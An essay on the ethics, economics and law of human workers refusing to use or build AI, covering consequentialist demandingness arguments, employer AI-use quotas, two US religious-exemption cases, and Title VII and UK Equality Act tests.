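The objection that someone else will do the work succeeds when the refuser's only aim is to reduce what the employer produces, a replacement who would do as much harm is ready to start, and her choice will influence nobody. If her salary would also support people who need it, a consequentialist will tell her to take the job. An ordinary applicant who secretly turns down a job at a weapons laboratory may be in this position, but a scientist with rare skills is not, because the employer would have to wait, pay more or accept someone less able.

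Coordinated refusals can make even ordinary workers hard to replace. Suppose ten chemists are qualified for one post at the weapons laboratory, and each would do 100 units of harm a year in it. If one of them declines, the post stays empty only if the other nine also decline. If each of the nine independently has a 50% chance of declining, there is a 1 in 512 chance that they all will, and her refusal prevents about 0.2 units of expected harm. If each has a 90% chance, the chance that they all decline rises to 39%, and her refusal prevents about 39 units of expected harm. So a principle that seems pointless when few people share it can become important as more adopt it. If her public refusal also persuades some of the others to decline, it prevents even more harm.

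Glover would add a point about fairness. He thinks a man who stops helping to push a car wrongs the others because they have to push harder, whereas someone who doesn't vote doesn't make voting harder for anyone else. A chemist who takes the post after nine colleagues have given it up is more like the man who stops pushing, because she makes their sacrifice useless.

Even if a whole profession refuses, an employer can train new people or recruit abroad. The refusal may then only delay the weapon or AI model until the employer finds staff. Delay can still do considerable good if it gives governments time to act.

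Someone who refuses because she believes taking part is wrong in itself doesn't have to win any of these arguments, because her reason doesn't depend on reducing the laboratory's output. If she is refusing in order to slow the work down, she could follow 80,000 Hours' advice and ask the employer what it would do without her.

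## The professional cost of refusing

An employer that can easily replace someone who refuses can also easily dismiss her. The prospect of losing her job affects three claims that people often confuse: that she may refuse however great the sacrifice, that she must refuse if the sacrifice is below some limit, and that refusing beyond that limit is admirable but optional. A mathematician could be sure that she may give up her career for her principles without thinking that her colleagues do wrong by keeping their jobs.

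### How much morality can ask

The demandingness objection is that a moral theory must be mistaken if it requires people to give up too much. Critics usually raise it against consequentialism. In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), Peter Singer argued that if we can prevent something very bad without giving up anything of comparable importance, we ought to do it. We would all wade into a shallow pond to save a drowning child, even if it ruined our clothes. But there is nearly always another distant person to save, so someone who followed the principle would have to keep giving until she was almost as badly off as the people she was helping. Singer accepts this conclusion, while his critics reject the principle because of it.

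Similarly, a consequentialist who thinks that AI does great harm has to give up her career if this would benefit others even slightly more than it would harm her. She also has to deny that people may always refuse, however much they would lose, because her own welfare counts as much as anyone else's. If she would lose 50 units of welfare by refusing and other people would gain 10, she ought not to refuse. Most people find this odd, since they think that people may put others first even when they lose more than the others gain.

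Strict consequentialism also leaves no room for acts that go beyond duty. J. O. Urmson's *Saints and Heroes* (1958) gives the example of a soldier who throws himself on a live grenade to save his comrades. Nobody could have demanded it of him, or blamed the other soldiers for not doing the same.

Samuel Scheffler proposed a compromise in *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982). He thinks people may always do what is best overall but don't always have to, because they may give their own lives extra weight. On his proposal, a person may choose a worse outcome if it is worse by no more than *M* times what she would sacrifice to bring about the better one.

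Scheffler permits a person to pass up the best outcome if the overall gain from it is less than *M* times her own sacrifice. Suppose an engineer's resignation would spare other people 100 units of harm but harm her by 30, for a net gain of 70. If *M* is 3, she may stay, because 70 is less than 3 × 30. If *M* is 2, she has to resign. Scheffler doesn't say what *M* should be. The same permission can apply to George the chemist when he turns down the weapons job. If taking it would be better by 20 units overall but he would sacrifice 15 by working against his convictions, he may refuse when *M* is 3.

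Shelly Kagan objected in *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?* (1984) that this permission would let people harm others for their own benefit. If *M* is 3, someone could inflict up to 4 units of harm on a stranger to save herself 1. Most people think we have to sacrifice much more to avoid harming someone than to help someone. A programmer can't justify stealing a neighbour's savings on the grounds that she would otherwise lose her own flat.

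How much someone is morally required to sacrifice to refuse a technology depends on what she would be doing if she complied. An engineer asked to write a program that copies artists' drawings should probably give up a good deal to avoid writing it. An office worker who has a chatbot polish her letters contributes so little to any wrong that it would be harsh to expect her to lose her job by refusing.

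Scheffler's permission also concerns what a person sacrifices herself, but other people often lose out when someone refuses. George's children would suffer if he stayed unemployed. The refugee charity's translator would leave letters unanswered, and a lecturer who never teaches her students to use AI may make it harder for them to find work. A consequentialist counts all these losses, and so would most other people, who would add that parents and teachers have special duties to the people who depend on them. A single person with savings can more plausibly say than George can that her refusal is her own business.

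### What employers demand

Many people can still avoid AI at work. *As bosses push workers to use AI* (Osmonbekov, 2026) cites a Gallup poll which found that 52% of American employees used it at work at least a few times a year in May 2026, up from 21% in 2023. The other 48% used it less often or not at all. Refusing starts to have professional consequences when an employer measures use.

Huxiu's *AI使用纳入绩效考核* (2026), an article in Chinese about AI use in staff appraisals, describes an internet company in Shenzhen that expects AI to generate more than 80% of its programmers' code. Programmers who fall short get worse quarterly reviews. Luo Fuli, who leads language model work at the electronics company Xiaomi, said publicly that team members who had fewer than 100 AI conversations a day could resign. Huxiu also cites a *Financial Times* report that the consultancy Accenture had linked promotion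 to AI use.

Eric Vaughan, the chief executive of the software company IgniteTech, replaced 80% of his staff after workers resisted AI, and says he would do it again (Puri, 2026, *Tech CEO Replaced 80% of Staff After Workers Refused to Embrace AI*). In a survey by Writer, which sells AI software to businesses, 60% of executives said they planned to lay off employees who can't or won't use AI, and 77% said people who refuse to become proficient won't be considered for promotion. These figures describe intentions, and Writer profits when managers worry about falling behind.

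Surveys of resistance to AI provide little evidence about refusal on principle. In a survey of 3,750 executives and employees in 14 countries, reported by Lichtenberg (2026), 54% of workers had bypassed their company's AI tools in the previous month and done the work by hand. Another 33% hadn't used AI at all. These people still had jobs when they answered, so many workers evidently avoid AI without immediate punishment. But their reason may have been that they found the tools slow or confusing, rather than a moral objection.

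About 29% of employees admitted to sabotaging their company's AI plans, according to Angelo (2026), in *Gen Z workers are so fearful AI will take their job*. Tangermann (2026), in *Gen Z Is Turning Against AI in an Incredible Way*, explains that "sabotage" in Writer's research ranges from entering company secrets into chatbots to refusing to use AI. An employer who accepts this definition will treat an employee who openly refuses to use AI like one who leaks confidential data.

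Employers who demand more use of AI don't necessarily get better work. In *When Less Is More*, Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied a medical-device company that required about 5,000 employees to each send its AI assistant at least 200 queries a month. Many stopped almost exactly at 200, and 31% of the queries were repeated or had nothing to do with work. The company then lowered the target to 100 at different times in different branches, which let the researchers compare them. The change reduced queries by 30%, and about nine tenths of the drop came from repeated or irrelevant ones. Monthly sales per salesperson rose by 7%.

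A refuser at this company could have met the target by asking the assistant 200 pointless questions, but she would have been using the tool she objected to and deceiving her employer. A quota like this is harder on people who object to AI on principle than on people who merely dislike it.

The Irish Times' *Companies rethinking approach of pushing staff to just use AI more* (2026) reported in July that some companies were changing their incentives for staff to use AI as the cost of the tools became a problem. But a company that wants its staff to use AI more economically may still not want them to avoid it.

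### Slower without AI, less respected with it

A refuser may also fall behind if her employer measures only results. In a 2023 experiment by Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang, professionals who could use ChatGPT finished short writing tasks 40% faster than those who couldn't, and graders rated their work 18% better. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found that customer-support workers with an AI assistant solved 15% more problems an hour, though the most experienced workers gained little. In experiments at three companies, Kevin Zheyuan Cui and colleagues found that programmers with an AI assistant completed 26% more tasks.

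Balaam relied on a contrary finding, that AI slowed experienced programmers down. But all these studies tested tools that are now out of date, and the penalty for doing without AI has probably grown since, especially in programming. The penalty also varies greatly between jobs. A support worker might lose her bonus over a 15% gap, while a mathematician who is second to prove a theorem may get no credit.

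Using AI can also hurt a worker's reputation. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Jessica Reif, Richard Larrick and Jack Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with more than 4,400 participants. People expected colleagues to think them lazier and less competent if they used AI, and participants did rate an employee who got help from AI as lazier, less competent and less diligent than one who got help from another source or none. In a simulated hiring task, managers who rarely used AI preferred candidates who didn't use it, while managers who were frequent users preferred candidates who did. The penalty was also smaller when AI was clearly useful for the job.

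In a 2025 *Harvard Business Review* article, Oguz Acar and colleagues reported a similar finding among 1,026 engineers at a technology company. The engineers all reviewed the same code. Those who believed its author had used AI rated the author's competence 9% lower on average, although they thought the code was just as good. They rated female authors 13% lower and male authors 6% lower.

A refuser may gain some respect from sceptical colleagues, which slightly offsets what she loses. But if managers who use AI value its use in others, this advantage will disappear as more managers adopt it. Some colleagues may also resent her for seeming to judge them, as some meat eaters resent vegetarians.

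### Erin Maus and David Durman

In 2026 two American employees asked to be excused from using AI because of their beliefs, and both employers agreed.

Erin Maus, a 34-year-old software engineer at a technology and entertainment company in North Carolina, is a Unitarian Universalist. The religious movement welcomes people of different beliefs and stresses the inherent worth of every person. In April she told her employer that AI conflicted with her religion, citing environmental and ethical concerns, and in mid-May it granted her request, according to *Futurism*. She now writes and reviews code by hand. "Just two years ago, how else would you do it?" she asked *Business Insider*, which saw an email confirming the arrangement.

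Maus relied on her own convictions because the Unitarian Universalist Association had not announced a position on AI, according to Jezebel's *Woman Successfully Nabs Religious Exemption from Using AI at Work* (2026). She also said she had finished her tasks as quickly as a colleague who used AI. One comparison can't show that AI makes no difference to programmers, but it may have reassured her employer that exempting her would not reduce her productivity much.

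David Durman, a 45-year-old research administrator at the University of Kentucky, edits grant applications and checks that they comply with the rules. He has been a humanist for about 30 years, and Maus's example helped inspire his request. The American Humanist Association helped him write to the university in late August. He met the university's equal opportunity office in mid-September and received approval on 25 September. Mollman (2026) reports in *Can you get a religious exemption from using AI at work?* that Durman found the process "very straightforward".

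Durman objects to generative AI but not to autocorrect. He believes that people who hand over decisions to a machine weaken their ability to reason and to act for human well-being. He also cites lost livelihoods, environmental damage and the "theft of human creativity" in his statement, which Mehta (2026) reproduces in *Atheist wins “religious exemption” to get out of using AI at work*. He says his beliefs require him to take personal responsibility for the morality of what he does, so he can't in good conscience use the technology or help it spread.

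The university excused him from personally using AI to do his work. He may still have to attend meetings that involve it, work with colleagues who use it and submit documents through websites that rely on it. A spokesman said the university could review such arrangements as technology and jobs change.

This exemption protects his own judgment and keeps him from taking part directly. It does almost nothing about his concerns over jobs and the environment, because the university is expanding its use of AI and his colleagues can go on using it. Durman doesn't claim otherwise, and told Osmonbekov that he wasn't trying to affect other people's work.

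The sources disagree slightly about what Durman was refusing. Yona (2026), in *A Win for the Human(ist)s*, writes that the university had asked him and others in his department to start using AI tools every day. Mollman says the university had only encouraged employees to use them, and that Durman acted before any requirement existed. If Mollman is right, the university gave up very little by agreeing.

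Neither case sets a legal precedent, because no court ruled on either. Nugent (2026), in *The right to not use AI at work*, describes both as agreements between employers and staff about how to do a job. He also doubts Durman's argument about responsibility, since a person can read a machine's suggestion and still judge it for himself. That is a fair reply, but it doesn't address the complaint about stolen work. Nugent adds that another humanist might think it immoral not to use AI where it makes people more productive. Deciding which of them understood humanism better wouldn't help an employer satisfy both.

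### The legal tests

Both employees relied on Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which requires American employers to accommodate their employees' religious beliefs and practices unless this would cause "undue hardship". Under federal rules quoted by J. J. Keller, these include beliefs about right and wrong that a person sincerely holds "with the strength of traditional religious views", whether or not the person believes in God. The rules take this standard from two Supreme Court cases about men who claimed exemption from military service without a conventional belief in God. The American Humanist Association's comparison between Durman and a wartime conscientious objector therefore has some basis in law.

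The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission enforces Title VII. Its *Section 12* (2021) explains that a protected religious belief can be unusual, seem unreasonable to others or be held by only one person. But it typically concerns ultimate questions about life, purpose and death, and is part of a comprehensive system of belief. Political and economic philosophies and personal preferences don't count by themselves. In one of the guide's examples, a woman refuses to cover a tattoo of her favourite band's logo and says the band is practically her religion, but her passion for the band isn't enough to make this a religious belief.

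As a result, two people with the same objection to AI can have different rights. Balaam's complaints about energy, data labellers and software licences are close to Durman's. Title VII protected Durman when he tied his complaints to thirty years of humanism, but it probably wouldn't protect an employee who presented Balaam's as a political view of the technology industry. One practical reason for the difference is that an employer can't excuse everyone from every task they disapprove of. But the difference is hard to defend morally, since the secular objector may be just as serious and may have better arguments.

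Employers rarely dispute sincerity, and the EEOC says believers don't lose their rights by failing to follow their beliefs scrupulously. Clearly inconsistent behaviour can still count against them. Durman turns off the AI features in his Google searches, which would have helped him if anyone had doubted his word. Misjudging a worker's sincerity can be expensive for an employer. An evangelical worker refused to use a hand scanner that recorded his hours because he feared it would give him the "mark of the beast" from the Book of Revelation. His employer had let people with injured hands use a keypad but wouldn't let him. A jury awarded him nearly $600,000, and an appeal court upheld the verdict, according to the National Law Review.

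The Supreme Court changed the test for undue hardship in *Groff v. DeJoy* (2023). Gerald Groff, an evangelical Christian, took a job delivering mail that generally didn't involve Sunday work. The Postal Service later agreed to make Sunday deliveries for Amazon and disciplined him when he refused to work on Sundays, and he eventually resigned. Lower courts had often let employers refuse any accommodation that cost more than a trifle. Employers must now show that an accommodation would impose "substantial increased costs in relation to the conduct of [their] particular business". Effects on colleagues matter only if they in turn affect the business, and colleagues' hostility to the idea of religious exemptions doesn't count.

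If an employee earning $70,000 a year needs 20% more time to do the same work without AI, exempting her costs her employer about $14,000 a year. The University of Kentucky, with more than 33,000 employees, could easily absorb that, but a firm of twenty people with thin profits might call the cost substantial. If AI later makes her colleagues four times as fast as she is, her employer would need four people working without AI to match one of them. Lawyers quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI Religious Objections at Work Emerge as New Employer Concern* (2026) expect engineers to be harder to accommodate than people who use AI only occasionally, and warn that an accommodation that is reasonable today may not be in a year. Maus's exemption may therefore be less secure than Durman's.

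In Britain, the Equality Act 2010 protects religious and philosophical beliefs. The main test comes from *Grainger v Nicholson* (2009), in which the Employment Appeal Tribunal held that a belief in man-made climate change and the moral duties that follow from it could qualify. The person must genuinely hold the belief, and it must be more than an opinion based on the information currently available. It must also concern a weighty aspect of human life, be serious and coherent, and be worthy of respect in a democratic society. An employment tribunal decided in 2020 that ethical veganism qualifies.

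Someone who refuses AI because it makes too many mistakes would probably fail this test, since her view depends on how good the tools are now. Someone who believes that people should never profit from work taken without consent has a better chance. But even if her belief is recognised, she isn't guaranteed an exemption, because British employers have no general duty to accommodate beliefs. She would usually have to argue that a rule requiring AI puts people who share her belief at a particular disadvantage, and that the employer can't justify the rule.

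| | US: Title VII | Britain: Equality Act 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Protected beliefs | Religious beliefs, and moral beliefs held with similar strength | Religious beliefs, and philosophical beliefs that meet the *Grainger* test |
| Usually excluded | Personal preferences; purely political or economic views | Opinions based on the present state of information |
| Employer's duty | To accommodate the employee | To avoid unjustified rules that disadvantage people who share the belief |
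| Employer's defence | Substantial increased costs for its business | The rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim |

### When others should bear part of the cost

The law determines how far an employer must accommodate an employee who refuses work on moral grounds, but not whether that requirement is fair. Medical ethicists have debated that question for decades, because doctors who refuse to perform abortions or help patients die can burden their patients.

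Julian Savulescu, in *Conscientious objection in medicine* (2006), argues that doctors shouldn't let their values determine which treatments their patients receive. People who won't provide a legal, beneficial treatment to a patient entitled to it shouldn't be doctors. He imagines an intensive-care doctor who won't treat people over 70 because he thinks they have had their fair share of life. No hospital should let him act on this view, even though it isn't absurd. In a later article with Udo Schuklenk, Savulescu added that doctors join the profession voluntarily and that the profession has a monopoly on the services they refuse to provide.

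Mark Wicclair defends conscientious objection because doctors forced to act against their deepest moral beliefs may lose their integrity, though he doesn't think this gives them an unlimited right to refuse. Dan Brock describes a common compromise, in which the doctor tells the patient about the treatment and refers her to a willing colleague, if this doesn't burden her unreasonably. Critics on both sides object to this compromise. A doctor who thinks abortion is murder may believe that a referral makes her complicit, and a patient in a remote town may have no other doctor to go to.

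Savulescu's argument about voluntary entry is much weaker against Maus than against a new doctor who objects to abortion. When Maus learned to program, the job meant writing code by hand. Groff was in a similar position, because his employer added Sunday deliveries after hiring him. An employer that changes a job for its own benefit can fairly be asked to share the burden this places on people who accepted the old one. Someone who applies for a job advertised as AI-assisted programming has less reason to complain.

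AI refusers also usually reject a tool rather than withhold a service, as the objecting doctor does. Durman's researchers still get their applications edited. In many jobs, then, the client loses at most some time. But sometimes the tool improves the result. A Swedish trial of breast screening, reported by Veronica Hernström and colleagues in 2025, found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women when AI helped radiologists and 5.0 when it didn't. A radiologist who refused that software on principle would expose her patients to a higher risk of a missed cancer, and perhaps of death, so Savulescu's objection would apply fully to her. Durman's own objection wouldn't necessarily extend to the software, because it isn't generative AI.

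Billing by the hour raises a simpler problem. Suppose a lawyer who refuses to use AI charges $300 an hour and spends ten hours on a contract she could have finished in four with it. If she says nothing, her client pays $1,800 extra for a principle he may not share. She could tell him beforehand and let him go elsewhere, or charge him for four hours and bear the loss herself. Charging for four hours seems fairer if he has no real alternative.

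Employers can also shift the burden to other staff. FordHarrison, a law firm, lists reassigning some AI-dependent tasks to other employees as a possible accommodation. This is similar to a doctor who objects to a procedure referring the patient to a colleague. It may satisfy a refuser who worries mainly about her own participation, although she may feel complicit in giving the work to someone else. If she wants to reduce the use of AI, it achieves nothing, because a colleague uses AI for the same work. That colleague might share her doubts but not hold a belief that the law protects. An employer should at least ask for volunteers and compensate them for the extra work.

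### Is refusal a privilege?

Sharon Freystaetter left a job in Silicon Valley over ethical concerns. She told *The Verge*, as Tangermann reports, that everyone in her immediate circle avoids AI except friends in computer science, who are "essentially mandated to use it". Those friends may fully agree with her but need their wages. The best-known refusers often risk less than these workers do. A Fields Medal winner won't lose a university post for declining to advise an AI company, but a new graduate may not pass probation without using their employer's coding assistant.

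Legal protection follows a similar pattern. Title VII doesn't cover freelancers or most employers with fewer than 15 staff. Durman had a role that looked permanent in a large institution with an equal opportunity office, and a national organisation's lawyer came to his meeting. Huxiu describes programmers at small Chinese companies who lack the leverage to negotiate an exemption and spend 500 to 1,000 yuan of their own wages each month on AI, because their employers expect them to use it but won't pay for it.

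Workers without a protected belief may be safer if they act together. Stinson, another law firm, points out that American labour law can protect employees who discuss or raise concerns about AI as a group, and that unions have begun to bargain over how employers introduce it. The law generally protects a joint complaint better than a joint refusal to do part of the job. But a union could negotiate an opt-out for everyone, including people who couldn't risk asking for one alone.

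If refusal is easier for secure people, that gives them less excuse for not refusing, and it doesn't make their refusal wrong. Suppose that people have a duty to avoid a certain kind of AI work unless this would cost them at least a tenth of their income. A tenured professor offered a $5,000 consultancy would lose much less than that by turning it down, so the duty applies to her. A contractor who would lose half her income and fall behind on her rent has no such duty, so her refusal would be admirable but optional. An employee who can get an exemption by writing a letter, as Durman did, can no longer say that she would lose her job by refusing.

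We should therefore be slow to blame people who comply to keep their livelihood. Lepora and Goodin treat the freedom to choose as one factor in how blameworthy complicity is, and a worker threatened with dismissal is less free. Some of the blame belongs to the manager who made the threat. But insecurity doesn't excuse everything. A junior engineer who is afraid of losing her job has a good excuse for using a chatbot to check her code, but a much weaker one for helping to build a weapon she believes will kill civilians.

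People with secure jobs also have to make sure that their refusal doesn't harm the careers of people below them. A professor who avoids AI in her own research gives up some of her results. If she forbids her doctoral students to use it, they may have fewer papers than their rivals when they start looking for jobs. She can explain her reasons and offer to supervise them without AI, but they should be able to decline that offer without losing her support.
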